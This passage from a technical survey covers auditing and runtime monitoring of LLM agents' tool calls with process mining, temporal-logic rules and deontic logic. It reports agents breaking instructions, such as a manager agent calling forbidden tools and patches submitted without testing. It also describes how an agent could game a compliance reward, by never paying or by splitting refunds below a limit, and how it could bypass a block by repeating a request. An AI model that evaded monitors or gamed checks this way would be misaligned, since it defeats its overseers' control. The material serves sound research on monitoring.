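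This is good evidence that agent behaviour can have a compact description, but much weaker evidence that the description is useful for auditing. How well a run fitted the automaton was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above successful ones. Predictions improved greatly when the researchers added details such as error rates and how surprising each step was, but they needed runs with known outcomes to train the predictor.

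The automata were also worst at detecting omissions. When the researchers deleted one event from a real trace, the automaton rejected the altered trace in 61% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. T2 is this kind of trace, since it is T1 with the approval deleted.

Learning a process model from a log also has a theoretical limit, because a log contains only positive examples, which show what did happen but not what can't happen. Gold showed in 1967 that positive examples alone are not enough, in general, to identify the underlying set of sequences. Any finite log fits a model that allows exactly the recorded traces, but it also fits many models that allow more, and recording more traces can never show that a model allows too much.

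### The manager that did the calculations itself

Discovery can still reveal things that developers do not expect. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025), a study from IBM Research, applied discovery to a small calculator application with three agents. A decomposer split up expressions, a calculator computed the results with arithmetic tools, and a manager delegated work to the other two. The manager had instructions not to call tools itself. All three agents used the language model Llama 3.3 70B.

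The researchers ran the application 290 times on the same input, 1 + 2 − 3 * 4 / 5, which contains each basic operation once. They turned the logs into a table with one row per tool call and treated each run as a case. They used the agent's name together with the tool's name as the activity. With only the tool names, the log would have shown an addition but not which agent performed it.

They then built two graphs. Process discovery produced one showing the order and frequency of the calls. Causal discovery, which infers from the calls' timing which ones depend on others, produced another with explicit branching points.

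The first graph showed that the calculator sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the input had none. The logs showed that the language model had added parentheses around parts of the expression for no apparent reason. More seriously, the second graph showed that in most runs the manager called the arithmetic tools itself instead of delegating.

Fournier and colleagues also wanted to separate intended from unintended variation. They call a branch a decision point if it comes from an instruction in the application's specification, and a variation point if it arises only because the language model behaves inconsistently. They tested one branch, where either the calculator or the manager performed the addition after the calculator had divided. They described this branch in a sentence and asked Llama 3.3 70B to find a matching instruction in the specification.

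The model found the instruction to multiply first, then divide, add and subtract, so the branch counted as a decision point. But this instruction explains only why an addition follows a division. As the researchers noted, it doesn't explain why the manager sometimes performed the addition. The branch therefore combined an intended order with an unintended change of agent, and the automatic comparison detected only the intended order.

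To fix the problem, the researchers gave the manager an empty list of tools in its configuration, but it still called some tools. It stopped only after they had also worded the task and the manager's role description more strictly. An advance proof based on the configuration would have relied on the assumption that an agent with an empty tool list can't call tools, which the log showed to be false.

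This was one toy application with one input, and 290 runs can still miss rare behaviour. Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs testing on real applications. The standard for judging the manager came from the developers, who had written that it must delegate. By frequency alone, calculating would have counted as normal behaviour, because the graph showed the manager doing it in most runs.

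### Standards taken from outcomes and instructions

*COMPASS*, by Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth, presents a method that uses discovery to improve an agent's prompt. The method has five phases: planning, collecting runs, turning them into an event log, analysing the log, and writing guidelines for the prompt. The researchers tested it on an agent that answers questions about semiconductor supply chains by writing database queries. The agent had three tools, which searched for an entity, described it and ran a query. With each version of the prompt, the agent attempted 69 questions 10 times each, for a total of 690 runs.

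Even at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise random variation, the agent wrote queries with different meanings for the same question. It went from searching to querying without looking at the entity's description more often in runs it had rated as failures (14%) than in those it had rated as successes (9%). After the researchers added a model of allowed and restricted actions to the prompt and told the agent about its limit of 10 cycles, these premature queries fell from 10% to 5%.

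A second change was an instruction to alternate between exploring and querying, which had a mixed effect on the agent's accuracy. The table shows the F1 score, which here compares the agent's query results with those of a reference query. A "hop" is one link that the query has to follow.

| Prompt | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
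| With action restrictions | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| With alternating phases | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The new prompts helped with easier questions but hurt performance on the hardest ones. Dorsch and colleagues attribute this to the fixed steps, which made the agent more reliable but also more rigid. An early query was considered undesirable because it was more common in runs that failed. That is a reason to discourage it, but hardly a reason to report it as a violation, since it was never forbidden in itself.

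*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its standard from the agents' instructions instead. It analyses 4,000 runs in which two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, tried to fix 500 software bugs with each of four language models. Its tool, Graphectory, turns each run into a graph whose nodes are distinct actions and whose arrows show the order of the actions and how the agent moved between folders, files and sections of code.

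A program then assigns most actions to one of three phases: locating the bug, patching the code or validating the patch. The phase depends on context, so running a test counts as locating before the agent changes the code and as validating afterwards. SWE-agent's prompt describes the phases in this order, so the researchers could check each run against that plan. Agents could return to earlier phases, but skipping or reordering phases counted as a violation.

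In one case, SWE-agent with the model DeepSeek-V3 spent six steps locating a bug, patched it in one step, and submitted the patch without running a test. The patch was correct, so a check of the outcome would have passed the run, but comparing the run with the plan showed that validation was missing.

Liu and colleagues also mined the runs for shared strategies, defined as sequences of phases that occur in at least 30% of a group. Successful runs typically went from locating to patching to validating, and failed ones were more repetitive. But for the hard bugs that SWE-agent fixed with DeepSeek-R1, the main shared strategy was to locate and patch, with no validation. An auditor who used this pattern as the standard would conclude that validation is unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model in the study, fixed more bugs than the weaker models but also showed more supposedly inefficient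 patterns.

The researchers then had a program monitor SWE-agent as it worked and intervene when the agent broke the plan or kept repeating itself without progress. They tested this on 86 combinations of bug and model where such problems had recurred. Depending on the model, 37% to 74% of runs violated the plan without the monitor, compared with 9% to 18% with it. The share of fixed bugs rose by 7 to 24 percentage points, but this comparison favors the monitor because, without it, a bug counted as fixed only if the agent succeeded in all of the repeated runs.

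### What the agent did and what it needed to do

Another difficulty is that the order of events can be accidental. If an agent looks up an order and then searches the returns policy, the search may depend on the lookup, or the agent may just have done it second. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system that turns repeated agent runs into mostly fixed workflows. The system requires one call to come before another only if the later call uses a value that must have come from the earlier one. On a set of travel dialogues, 93% of the dependencies found by a simplified version of this rule were real, compared with 58% for a program that assumed each call depended on the one before it.

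In one test, the system compiled three runs that requested money through the payment service Venmo into a workflow. This reduced 34 calls to 11, mostly by removing documentation lookups and repeated attempts. The researchers then withheld each run in turn and allowed the workflow only the ways of finding the recipient that occurred in the other two. The workflow passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one run, where the recipient was in the phone's contacts but both of the other runs had used the Venmo friend list. In those cases, the workflow stopped and asked for help instead of guessing whom to charge.

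The system did not produce a workflow for a second task because the logs did not show whether the agent had added songs to a playlist or removed them. El Yadouni and Li conclude that traces record the path an agent took but not which paths would have worked. They learned this partly from their own mistake. They had first claimed that both ways of finding the recipient were necessary, but the phone's contacts alone were enough for all three runs.

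Data dependencies do not capture obligations either. If the retailer's payment service doesn't ask for an approval number, the payment uses no data from the approval, so by this test the agent could pay without approval. *TraceCompiler* has a separate label for actions that a policy requires, but somebody has to know the policy to apply the label.

### Why frequency does not give permission

A model mined from the refund log can be badly misleading. The agent went from the lookup straight to the payment twice, but from the lookup to the approval only once. The filter of Cho and colleagues drops a transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way to continue from that state. Here it removes the steps from L to A, L to L, L to S and P to V. The only remaining route from the start is I, L, P, N, which skips the approval.

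This is T2, the run in which the agent paid 800 euros without approval and never reversed the payment. It is now the only one of the four runs that fits the model perfectly. T1 deviates from the model even though it followed the policy in every respect. T4 also deviates from the model, because the filter has removed the reversal that R4 requires.

Four traces are too few for reliable process discovery, but a larger log has the same problem. If the agent pays without approval in 1,000 runs and reverses the payment in one, the mined model will show the unapproved payment as the normal route and the reversal as noise. Keeping all the rare transitions doesn't help, because the model then accepts the violations too.

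*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), a paper on improving agents from their logs, contains a small real example. It mines the runs of an agent that decides on access requests and groups the agent's answers by meaning. One group has 58 answers, another has 37, and three answers stand alone. The logs do not show which decisions were right, so a user has to pick out the desirable group. The paper treats the three single answers as negligible. This may be reasonable for improving a prompt, but a single wrongly admitted person can be what an auditor of access control is looking for.

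Mining only successful runs would not keep violations out of the model, because T2 would count as a success, and so would the many *BABA-Bench* runs that reached their outcomes while breaking a procedural rule. The retailer could keep violations out by mining only runs that an auditor has found compliant. But the auditor would already need the rules to select those runs, and the model would still flag any proper action that did not occur in them.

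*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) measures how varied an agent's actions and routes are, and calls these measures "descriptive rather than normative". A sudden change in them is a reason to look at the traces, but it doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong.

An auditor can still use a mined graph to find questions to ask. The refund graph shows that the agent sometimes goes straight from the lookup to the payment, so the auditor can ask the retailer whether this is acceptable for an 800-euro refund. The retailer's answer is R2, which the auditor can check without a model of everything else the agent does.

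## Rules over event order, checked after a run and during it

R2 is a declarative constraint because it restricts one action (paying more than 500 euros) and leaves the rest of the run open. Before a program can check such a rule, someone has to write it in a language with an exact meaning, and BPM researchers often use DECLARE. *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022) traces DECLARE to three earlier lines of research, on business processes, web services and clinical guidelines.

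DECLARE consists of templates that an analyst fills in with activities. Precedence(a, b) means that b may occur only if a has occurred earlier. Response(a, b) means that b must occur at some point after every a. R1 is Precedence(I, P) and R3 is Response(P, N). R2 is Precedence(A, P) with an added condition on the amount.

Di Ciccio and Montali call such a set of constraints open, in contrast to a closed process model.

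### From templates to formulas

Each template stands for a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). This logic adds operators to ordinary logic so that a formula about one event can refer to events before and after it. Four of them are enough here:

| Operator | Name | Holds at a position in the trace if |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | there is a next event and φ holds there |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ holds there or at some later position |
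| □φ | always | φ holds there and at every later position |
| ◆φ | once | φ holds there or at some earlier position |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position. With → for "if … then", the first three rules of the refund policy are:

- **R1:** □(P → ◆I)
- **R2:** □(P and amount > 500 → ◆A)
- **R3:** □(P → ◇N)

In T1 (I L A P N), I and A come before the payment (P) and N comes after it, so T1 satisfies all three formulas. T3 (I L L S A P N) also satisfies them, because none of the formulas involves the second lookup or the search. In T2 (I L P N), I comes before the payment and N comes after it, but there is no A, so T2 satisfies R1 and R3 and violates R2.

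The formulas also give the right result for the traces on which methods based on a prescribed path gave misleading results. The trace L I A P N, which contains a harmless swap, passes, and so does a run with ten superfluous lookups. I L P A N fails because the approval comes late, and I L P A P N fails because the payment is made twice.

But this openness means that the trace with the doubled refund, I L L A A P P N N, still satisfies R1 to R3. Nothing in the policy forbids a second payment, and one approval satisfies Precedence for any number of later payments. Alignment, by contrast, gave this run a low score. To catch it with DECLARE, the retailer has to add a rule, such as AtMostOne(P), which allows only one payment, or AlternatePrecedence(A, P), which requires a new approval before each one.

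Linear temporal logic originally described infinite traces. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, point out that this does not suit business processes, whose cases are supposed to end. Suppose the retailer also requires the agent to search the returns policy after every notification and to notify the customer after every search. An endless run could satisfy both rules by alternating the two actions forever, but a finite run could not contain either action without breaking one, because the last action would always need another after it. Since R3 requires a notification after each payment, the agent could never pay anyone without breaking a rule.

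A program can find this contradiction before the agent runs, because it only has to examine the rules. This check recovers a small part of the design-time checking that is lost without a process model. It shows whether compliance is possible, though not whether the agent will comply.

### Amounts and repeated payments

R2 depends on a number, but basic LTLf can only refer to events by name. The simplest solution is to label the events before checking them, so that a payment above 500 euros becomes a "large payment" and the formula needs no arithmetic.

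Di Ciccio and Montali give an example of why such conditions are necessary. In a log with six kinds of trace, customers pay between 20 and 800 euros, and staff inspect some payments. The rule that an inspection follows every payment fails for half the traces. If the rule covers only payments of 100 euros or more, it holds for every trace.

A rule that compares several events needs variables as well as labels. For example, the retailer may require that "for every payment of x euros on order y, there is an earlier approval of at least x euros on order y". To check a recorded run, a program can replace the variables with each order and amount in the log and check the resulting formulas one by one. Elkoussy and Perez handle variables this way in AgentLTL.

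Writing the formula also exposes choices that the policy left open. If the agent splits the refund into two payments of 400 euros, neither exceeds the limit, so the formula for R2 passes without an approval. The agent broke the policy only if "above 500 euros" refers to the whole refund rather than to each payment, and in that case the program has to add up the payments.

R3 leaves a similar choice, because a single notification at the end satisfies Response(P, N) for any number of earlier payments. If each payment needs its own notification, the rule has to match notifications with payments, for example by payment number.

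### Rules whose trigger never occurs

If a customer withdraws the request after the agent has looked up the order, the trace is I L. It satisfies R1, R2 and R3 because it contains no payment. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

The verdict is correct for that run but can make a summary misleading. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 runs in a log contain a refund above 500 euros, and the agent skipped the approval in 5 of them. R2 holds in 99.5% of all runs, but in only half of the runs where it applied.

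Di Ciccio and Montali therefore distinguish a constraint's activation from its target. For R2, the large payment is the activation and the earlier approval is the target. A program can't always identify these from the formula. R3 is logically equivalent to "either no payment ever occurs, or there is a notification after which no payment occurs", which doesn't mark the payment as the activation. The analyst has to specify the activation separately, and an audit can then report how often each rule was activated and how often it held.

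Elkoussy and Perez encountered vacuous satisfaction in an experiment with agents that answered questions about program code. Their rule required every identifier in the answer, such as a file or function name, to appear in a file that the agent had read. When a stricter prompt told the agents to either answer from what they had read or refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's runs that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. But only 3.4% of its runs both satisfied the rule and gave a correct answer. Most of the increase came from refusals, which satisfy the rule because an answer like "I don't know" contains no identifiers to check.

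A rule can also fail a run that complies with the policy. AgentLTL has a predicate Before(a, b), which compares the first occurrences of two tools and is false if either is missing. The trace I L contains no payment and so needs no approval, yet Before(A, P) would fail on it, while Precedence(A, P) passes. An auditor who translates a policy into such predicates should test them on runs where the trigger is absent.

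### Verdicts on an unfinished run

While a run is still going on, a monitor has only the beginning of the trace, and the agent may yet do what a rule requires. De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts, which they take from earlier work on runtime verification:

- **Permanently satisfied:** the events so far satisfy the rule, and no continuation can change that.
- **Temporarily satisfied:** the events so far satisfy the rule, but some continuation would violate it.
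- **Temporarily violated:** the events so far do not satisfy the rule, but some continuation would.
- **Permanently violated:** no continuation can satisfy the rule any more.

For T2, the verdicts change as follows:

| Events so far | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| I | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
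| I L | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| I L P | permanently satisfied | permanently violated | temporarily violated |
| I L P N | permanently satisfied | permanently violated | temporarily satisfied |

After I L P, the customer's identity is on record, so no later event can violate R1. The agent has made a large payment without approval, so no later event can undo the violation of R2. R3 still requires a notification, which arrives with the next event. R3 never becomes permanently satisfied, because the agent could always make another payment. When the run ends, the temporary verdicts become final.

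The monitor doesn't have to try out possible continuations. For every LTLf formula there is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. One way to build this automaton is to ask, after each event, what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. For R3, this is initially just R3 itself. After a payment, it is R3 plus "eventually N", and after the notification it is R3 alone again. Each different remainder becomes a state of the automaton, so R3 has two states. R2 has three:

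| Rule | State | What changes it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | no approval yet | an approval, or a large payment | temporarily satisfied |
| R2 | approved | nothing | permanently satisfied |
| R2 | paid without approval | nothing | permanently violated |
| R3 | no notification due | a payment | temporarily satisfied |
| R3 | notification due | a notification | temporarily violated |

A state is accepting if a trace that ends there satisfies the rule. The verdict is permanent if the current state and every state that can be reached from it by following the arrows are all accepting or all non-accepting. Otherwise it is temporary. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that this labelling is correct. At run time, the monitor only has to store one state per rule and update it with each event.

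If the rules are checked separately, a violation may be discovered later than necessary. Suppose the retailer also allows at most one notification per case, and the agent pays an approved refund in two instalments. After I L A P N P, R3 requires another notification and the new rule forbids one. Neither rule is permanently violated yet, but the agent can no longer satisfy both.

A monitor can detect this at the second payment if it combines the automata of all rules into one, in which each state is a combination of the individual automata's states. The combined automaton can become large, since twenty rules with three states each give up to 3.5 billion combinations, although many may be unreachable.

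### What a monitor can block

The four verdicts show when a monitor has grounds to block an action. Suppose the agent has done I and L and now requests a payment of 800 euros. The monitor can provisionally add P to the trace and check the rules. R2 would become permanently violated, so the monitor can refuse the request before any money moves. The same check works for R1.

R3, by contrast, can't be violated until the run ends, because the agent can still send the required notification before then. The same is true of R4, because the agent can still reverse an unapproved payment. AgentLTL therefore leaves such rules to a check of the completed run. R4 also applies only after a violation of R2, and De Giacomo and colleagues extend the logic so that one rule can refer to another's verdict like this.

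The retailer can make R3 easier to enforce by adding a deadline. If the notification must be one of the three events after the payment and the first two were something else, the monitor can block any third action except N. If the agent has to call a tool to finish, as in AgentLTL's example runs, the retailer can instead forbid that call while a notification is due. Neither change makes the agent send the notification, and neither helps if the agent crashes after paying.

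A monitor that blocks actions also has less information than an auditor, because it must judge the payment when the agent requests it, before there is a result. It must wait for the result of the approval request, because a request that the manager hasn't answered is not yet an A. An implementation that treated both calls alike could let the agent pay as soon as the agent had asked for permission.

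### What monitoring tools offer

In 2015, Ly and colleagues drew on 60 papers and five case studies to define ten functionalities for compliance monitoring. They compared 14 approaches, none of which fully supported more than seven of the ten. The table applies the functionalities to the refund example and includes the study's ratings of two tools that some of its authors had developed. MobuconLTL uses automata like those above, and MobuconEC uses the event calculus, a logic with explicit times and values.

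| Functionality | Refund example | MobuconEC | MobuconLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The agent must notify the customer within 24 hours. | yes | partly |
| Data | Only refunds above 500 euros need approval. | yes | no |
| Resources | The approver must be a manager. | yes | no |
| Activities with a duration | An approval request stays open until the manager answers. | yes | yes |
| Activity life cycles | Every answer belongs to an open request. | yes | no |
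| Several instances of a rule | The agent makes two payments but announces only one. | yes | no |
| Reacting to violations | The monitor reports an unapproved payment and keeps checking. | yes | yes |
| Anticipating violations | The monitor warns that two rules now conflict. | no | yes |
| Explaining the cause | The monitor identifies which rules conflict. | no | yes |
| Degree of compliance | A notification ten minutes late counts less than one two days late. | partly | partly |

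MobuconEC can compare amounts and deadlines. Anticipating a conflict would require it to reason about all future times and values, which no algorithm can do in general. MobuconLTL can anticipate conflicts because its automata are finite, but they would need too many states to track data. The retailer can avoid this trade-off for R2 by labelling large payments in advance, but it cannot easily do the same for a rule that matches order numbers, because new orders keep arriving.

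Some tools trade early warning of violations for more expressive rules. Ly and colleagues describe MONPOLY, a monitor for security policies whose rules can combine data with exact time limits. MONPOLY uses metric first-order temporal logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to agents' tool calls.

A decade later, Ly, Maggi and colleagues (2026) looked back on their framework in *Reflection on compliance monitoring in business processes*. They count five verdicts, adding conflict between rules to the four above, but differ on how well compliance monitoring has succeeded in practice. Maggi sees it as a central reason why industry is adopting declarative methods, because experts often can't foresee how a process will unfold but do know which rules must hold. Van der Aalst finds that most organisations still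 struggle with it and that commercial products often reduce it to simple queries and dashboards. He suspects there is too little regulatory pressure.

Both may be right, since a product can include declarative rules without offering the more demanding functions in the table. Maggi's argument applies even more strongly to AI agents, whose operators know less about how a run will unfold. The joint part of the retrospective also mentions unreliable black-box agents as a reason to detect problems immediately.

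### Enforcing rules on language models

AgentLTL is a direct test of these ideas on agents. Its rules can refer to every part of a typed tool call, and users can add their own tests as small functions. Each rule κ has a weight w, and the compliance score of a run is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

With equal weights for R1, R2 and R3, T1 and T3 score 1 and T2 scores 0.67. This corrects the ranking from the alignment scores. A run with a serious violation can still score high, since one that breaks only R2 in a policy of 20 equally weighted rules scores 0.95. An auditor therefore needs the verdict on each rule, which AgentLTL also reports.

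Elkoussy and Perez tested the system on 12 workflow templates with patterns such as loops, branches and processing every item in a list. The tools performed simple arithmetic and had meaningless names such as "tool_a", so that a model could not guess the procedure from them. Each task required between 2 and 50 calls. A program executed the procedure correctly and derived six kinds of rules from the resulting reference run:

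| What the rules cover | Weight per rule |
|---|---|
| Taking the right branch | 2 |
| Arguments stated in the prompt | 1.5 |
| Order of the whole sequence | 4 |
| Order of pairs of calls | 3 |
| Number of calls to each tool | 3 |
| Exact arguments, including calculated values | 1 |

These rules are much stricter than the refund policy. If I L A P N were the reference run, T3 would break the rule on the number of lookups, and the harmless swap L I A P N would break the rule on order. The experiment therefore measures how well agents follow a fixed procedure, even though the language could express a looser policy.

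Seven models each attempted 360 runs in three settings. In the baseline, the program only scored the completed run. With block-and-warn, the monitor blocked a call that broke a rule and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. With soft-block, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table shows mean compliance and the share of correct final answers.

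| Model | Compliance: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
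| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Blocking calls that break a rule should improve compliance somewhat by itself, but the agents also responded to the warnings, repeating the blocked call unchanged after only about 2% of them.

The effect on the answers was less favourable. The average share of correct answers rose by 2 percentage points, but only because of large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other five models gave fewer correct answers than in the baseline. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which without enforcement followed the whole sequence in only 15% of checks but usually answered correctly. With block-and-warn, it followed the sequence in 66% of checks but answered correctly much less often. Elkoussy and Perez say they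 have no principled account of when enforcement helps.

Ending runs early did more harm. Under soft-block, all seven models answered correctly less often than in the baseline, by an average of 13 percentage points, and three models had lower compliance than in either of the other settings. A terminated agent can't correct its mistake or complete the remaining steps. In the refund example, a monitor that ended the run after I L A P because of a minor violation would prevent the notification that R3 requires. The arithmetic tools had no lasting effects, so the experiment doesn't show the damage that an interrupted payment or booking could cause.

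These results don't settle how a retailer should enforce R2. Under block-and-warn, the agent could pay 800 euros without approval by making the same request twice. Enforcing R2 requires a block that repeating the request cannot override, while still letting the agent obtain approval and continue. AgentLTL has such a block, but the experiment always combined it with termination after repeated violations.

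### Training on the score

The compliance score can also serve as a training reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained their small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a reward that was half compliance score and one quarter answer correctness. The training set had 300 examples from 15 simplified templates.

On the 360 benchmark tasks, mean compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and the share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. The average number of tool calls fell from 51 to 9, because the untrained model had often called tools repeatedly without making progress. Correct answers also rose from 8% to 46% on 39 tasks with patterns absent from the model's training, and from 23% to 62% on another 39 with familiar patterns but new tool names. This suggests that the model learned more than particular sequences of tool names. It got worse on a set of seven tasks with nested loops, and it never solved the hardest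 template, which combined nested loops with branches.

Even after an agent has been trained on a check, the check is still good evidence of whether the agent followed the rule. When a reliable log contains an 800-euro payment, the agent complied with R2 if the log also contains an earlier approval, and broke R2 if it doesn't.

Training an agent on a rule makes a good score on that rule weaker evidence of good conduct in general. Before training, an agent that always obtains approval may do so because it handles refunds carefully, and the auditor might expect similar care in matters that no rule covers. Training on R2 selects for compliance with R2, so compliance afterwards is much weaker evidence of anything else.

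Training can also reward an agent for exploiting gaps in the rules. An agent trained only on R1 to R3 could get a perfect score by never paying a refund, because all three rules would hold vacuously. It could also split large refunds into payments of 400 euros. Elkoussy and Perez argue that their model did not exploit the score with valid but useless runs, since its answers improved along with its compliance. This is good evidence against that exploit, because an agent that did nothing would not answer correctly, but it is weaker evidence against exploits that leave the answer correct, such as splitting refunds. Their test tasks had new procedures and tool names but the same kinds of rules as in training.

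A retailer that trains its agent on some of its rules should therefore reserve others for auditing only. It should also report how often each rule was activated. If R2's compliance rate rises while the number of refunds above 500 euros falls sharply, the agent may have learned to avoid triggering the rule.

### How much history a check needs

Other systems also check an agent's actions before they take effect, but they differ in how much of the run they take into account. Elkoussy and Perez compare AgentLTL with three of them:

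- AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, applies rules to each step.
- PCAS, by Palumbo and colleagues, represents the state of a system with several agents and queries it in Datalog, a logic-based query language.
- A method by Winston, Winston and Just translates policies into conditions for a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together.

Elkoussy and Perez consider all three limited in reasoning about the order of events over many steps, though they are describing competitors. The limitation also matters less for some rules than for others. R2 needs only one fact about the past, so a check of the payment step alone can enforce it if the order database records the approval. A query over shared state could also find an approval that a different agent obtained. A solver would be well suited to adding up partial payments and comparing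 the total with the limit, if it is given the earlier amounts.

However, the stored fact has to be accurate at the moment of the payment. An auditor who looks at the database afterwards may find an approval that the manager gave only after the agent had paid, as in I L P A N. To detect this, the auditor needs to know the order of the two events.

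## Obligations, permissions and violations that can be made good

In T4 (I L P V N), the agent broke R2 by paying without approval and then reversed the payment, as R4 requires. A monitor marks R2 as permanently violated in this run, as it does in T2 (I L P N), where the agent left the payment in place. The verdict on R4 differs between the two runs, but separate verdicts don't show that obeying R4 makes good the breach of R2. To show this, a checker needs rules that still apply after an agent has broken them. Logicians study such rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

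### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, takes three definitions from a working group on legal standards:

- **Obligation:** an act or situation to which someone is legally bound, so that failing to bring it about is a violation.
- **Prohibition:** an act or situation that someone should avoid, so that bringing it about is a violation.
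- **Permission:** the absence of any obligation or prohibition to the contrary.

A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. Nobody can violate a permission, since an agent that may search the returns policy doesn't have to. Permissions matter because they switch other rules on and off. For example, the manager's approval in R2 lifts a prohibition on paying.

*Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (Amantea, Robaldo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes positive permissions, which a rule states, from negative ones, which exist only because no rule forbids the act. The 800-euro payment in T1 rests on a positive permission and the search in T3 on a negative one. A retailer that wants tighter control can accept only positive permissions, in which case the search would be a violation until somebody adds a rule that allows it.

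Obligations also differ in how long they last and what fulfils them:

| Obligation | The agent breaks it if | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | the required act never happens while the obligation is in force | After paying, the agent must notify the customer (R3). |
| Maintenance | the required condition fails at any moment while the obligation is in force | The agent must refrain from paying until it has verified the customer's identity (R1). |
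| Punctual | the required act doesn't happen in the single step where the obligation is in force | The agent must state the order number when it pays. |

An achievement obligation is preemptive if the agent can fulfil it before it comes into force. R3 is not preemptive, because a message sent before the payment can't confirm it. An obligation is perdurant if it survives its own violation. For example, if the retailer requires a notification within 24 hours and the agent misses the deadline, the agent should still notify the customer. A single temporal formula with a deadline is permanently violated after 24 hours and imposes no further requirement, so the analyst has to add another formula without the deadline.

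Governatori encoded the complaint-handling section of an Australian telecommunications code and found 90 different achievement obligations but only 11 maintenance obligations. If other regulations have a similar mix, blocking actions will enforce only a small part of their requirements.

### When one rule overrides another

Many rules have exceptions. Amantea and colleagues encoded part of the GDPR for a hospital in Turin that treats patients at home:

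- **G1:** The hospital must not process personal data.
- **G2:** If the patient has consented, the hospital may process the data.
- **Priority:** G2 overrides G1.

Without the priority, a program would derive that processing after consent is both forbidden and permitted. Defeasible logic avoids this contradiction because a rule's conclusion holds only if no stronger rule defeats it. The prohibition applies from the start of each case until the hospital records the patient's consent. Consent also triggers a maintenance obligation, since the hospital must be able to prove at any time that the patient agreed.

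The GDPR also allows processing on other grounds, such as a contract or the patient's vital interests. The researchers added each ground as another permission with its own priority and left G1 unchanged. An analyst working in temporal logic would instead rewrite the prohibition as "no processing without consent, a contract or a vital interest". The verdicts would be the same, but a long set of rules written this way would be harder to keep correct as the law changes.

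An encoding can set priorities between rules and still misstate the law. Amantea and colleagues treat a withdrawal of consent as if the patient had never consented, whereas under the GDPR a withdrawal leaves earlier processing lawful. If a patient withdrew consent today, an auditor using this encoding would fault an agent that opened the patient's record yesterday. The encoding also reduces consent to a single yes-or-no fact, although the GDPR requires consent for specific purposes. An agent that had consent to use data for treatment but used it for advertising would pass the audit.

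### The verdict on T4

Governatori calls a trace strongly compliant if it violates no norm, and weakly compliant if every violated norm has been compensated for. He writes a duty and its compensation as a chain, joined by the symbol ⊗. For the refund policy, the chain is

no payment above 500 euros without approval ⊗ reverse the payment.

The part after ⊗ becomes an obligation only when the agent violates the part before it. Assuming that the retailer accepts a reversal as making good the breach, the four traces fall into three classes:

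| Trace | Payment without approval? | Reversal? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T3 | no | not needed | strongly compliant |
| T4 | yes | yes | weakly compliant |
| T2 | yes | no | not compliant |

Neither a pass nor a fail describes T4 well. A fail would score it the same as T2, so an agent that repaired its mistakes would look no better than one that ignored them. If T4 passed, it would score the same as T1, which would hide that 800 euros left the account without approval. The retailer could merge R2 and R4 into "obtain approval or reverse the payment", but paying before approval would then be an ordinary, permitted option, and an agent could pay and reverse repeatedly without any violation on its record.

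A chain can have more than two parts. For example, if the reversal fails because the customer has closed the account, the agent might have to report the loss to the finance department. Under Governatori's definition, the report would make good the failed reversal and therefore the original breach. He also offers a stricter version in which only the reversal would make good the original breach.

Some violations can't be made good. An agent that sends a customer's medical details to a stranger can ask the stranger to delete them, but it can't undo the disclosure. The legislator or the operator decides whether a later action counts as compensation, and an auditor can't determine this from the log.

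### An invented Privacy Act

Can temporal logic express such rules? Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that it might not be suitable. His example is an invented Privacy Act whose sections have the same logical structure as real Australian provisions:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order that authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
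3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds of information, then destroys the personal information unread. Has it complied? Governatori's argument that it hasn't, and that temporal logic gets this wrong, runs as follows:

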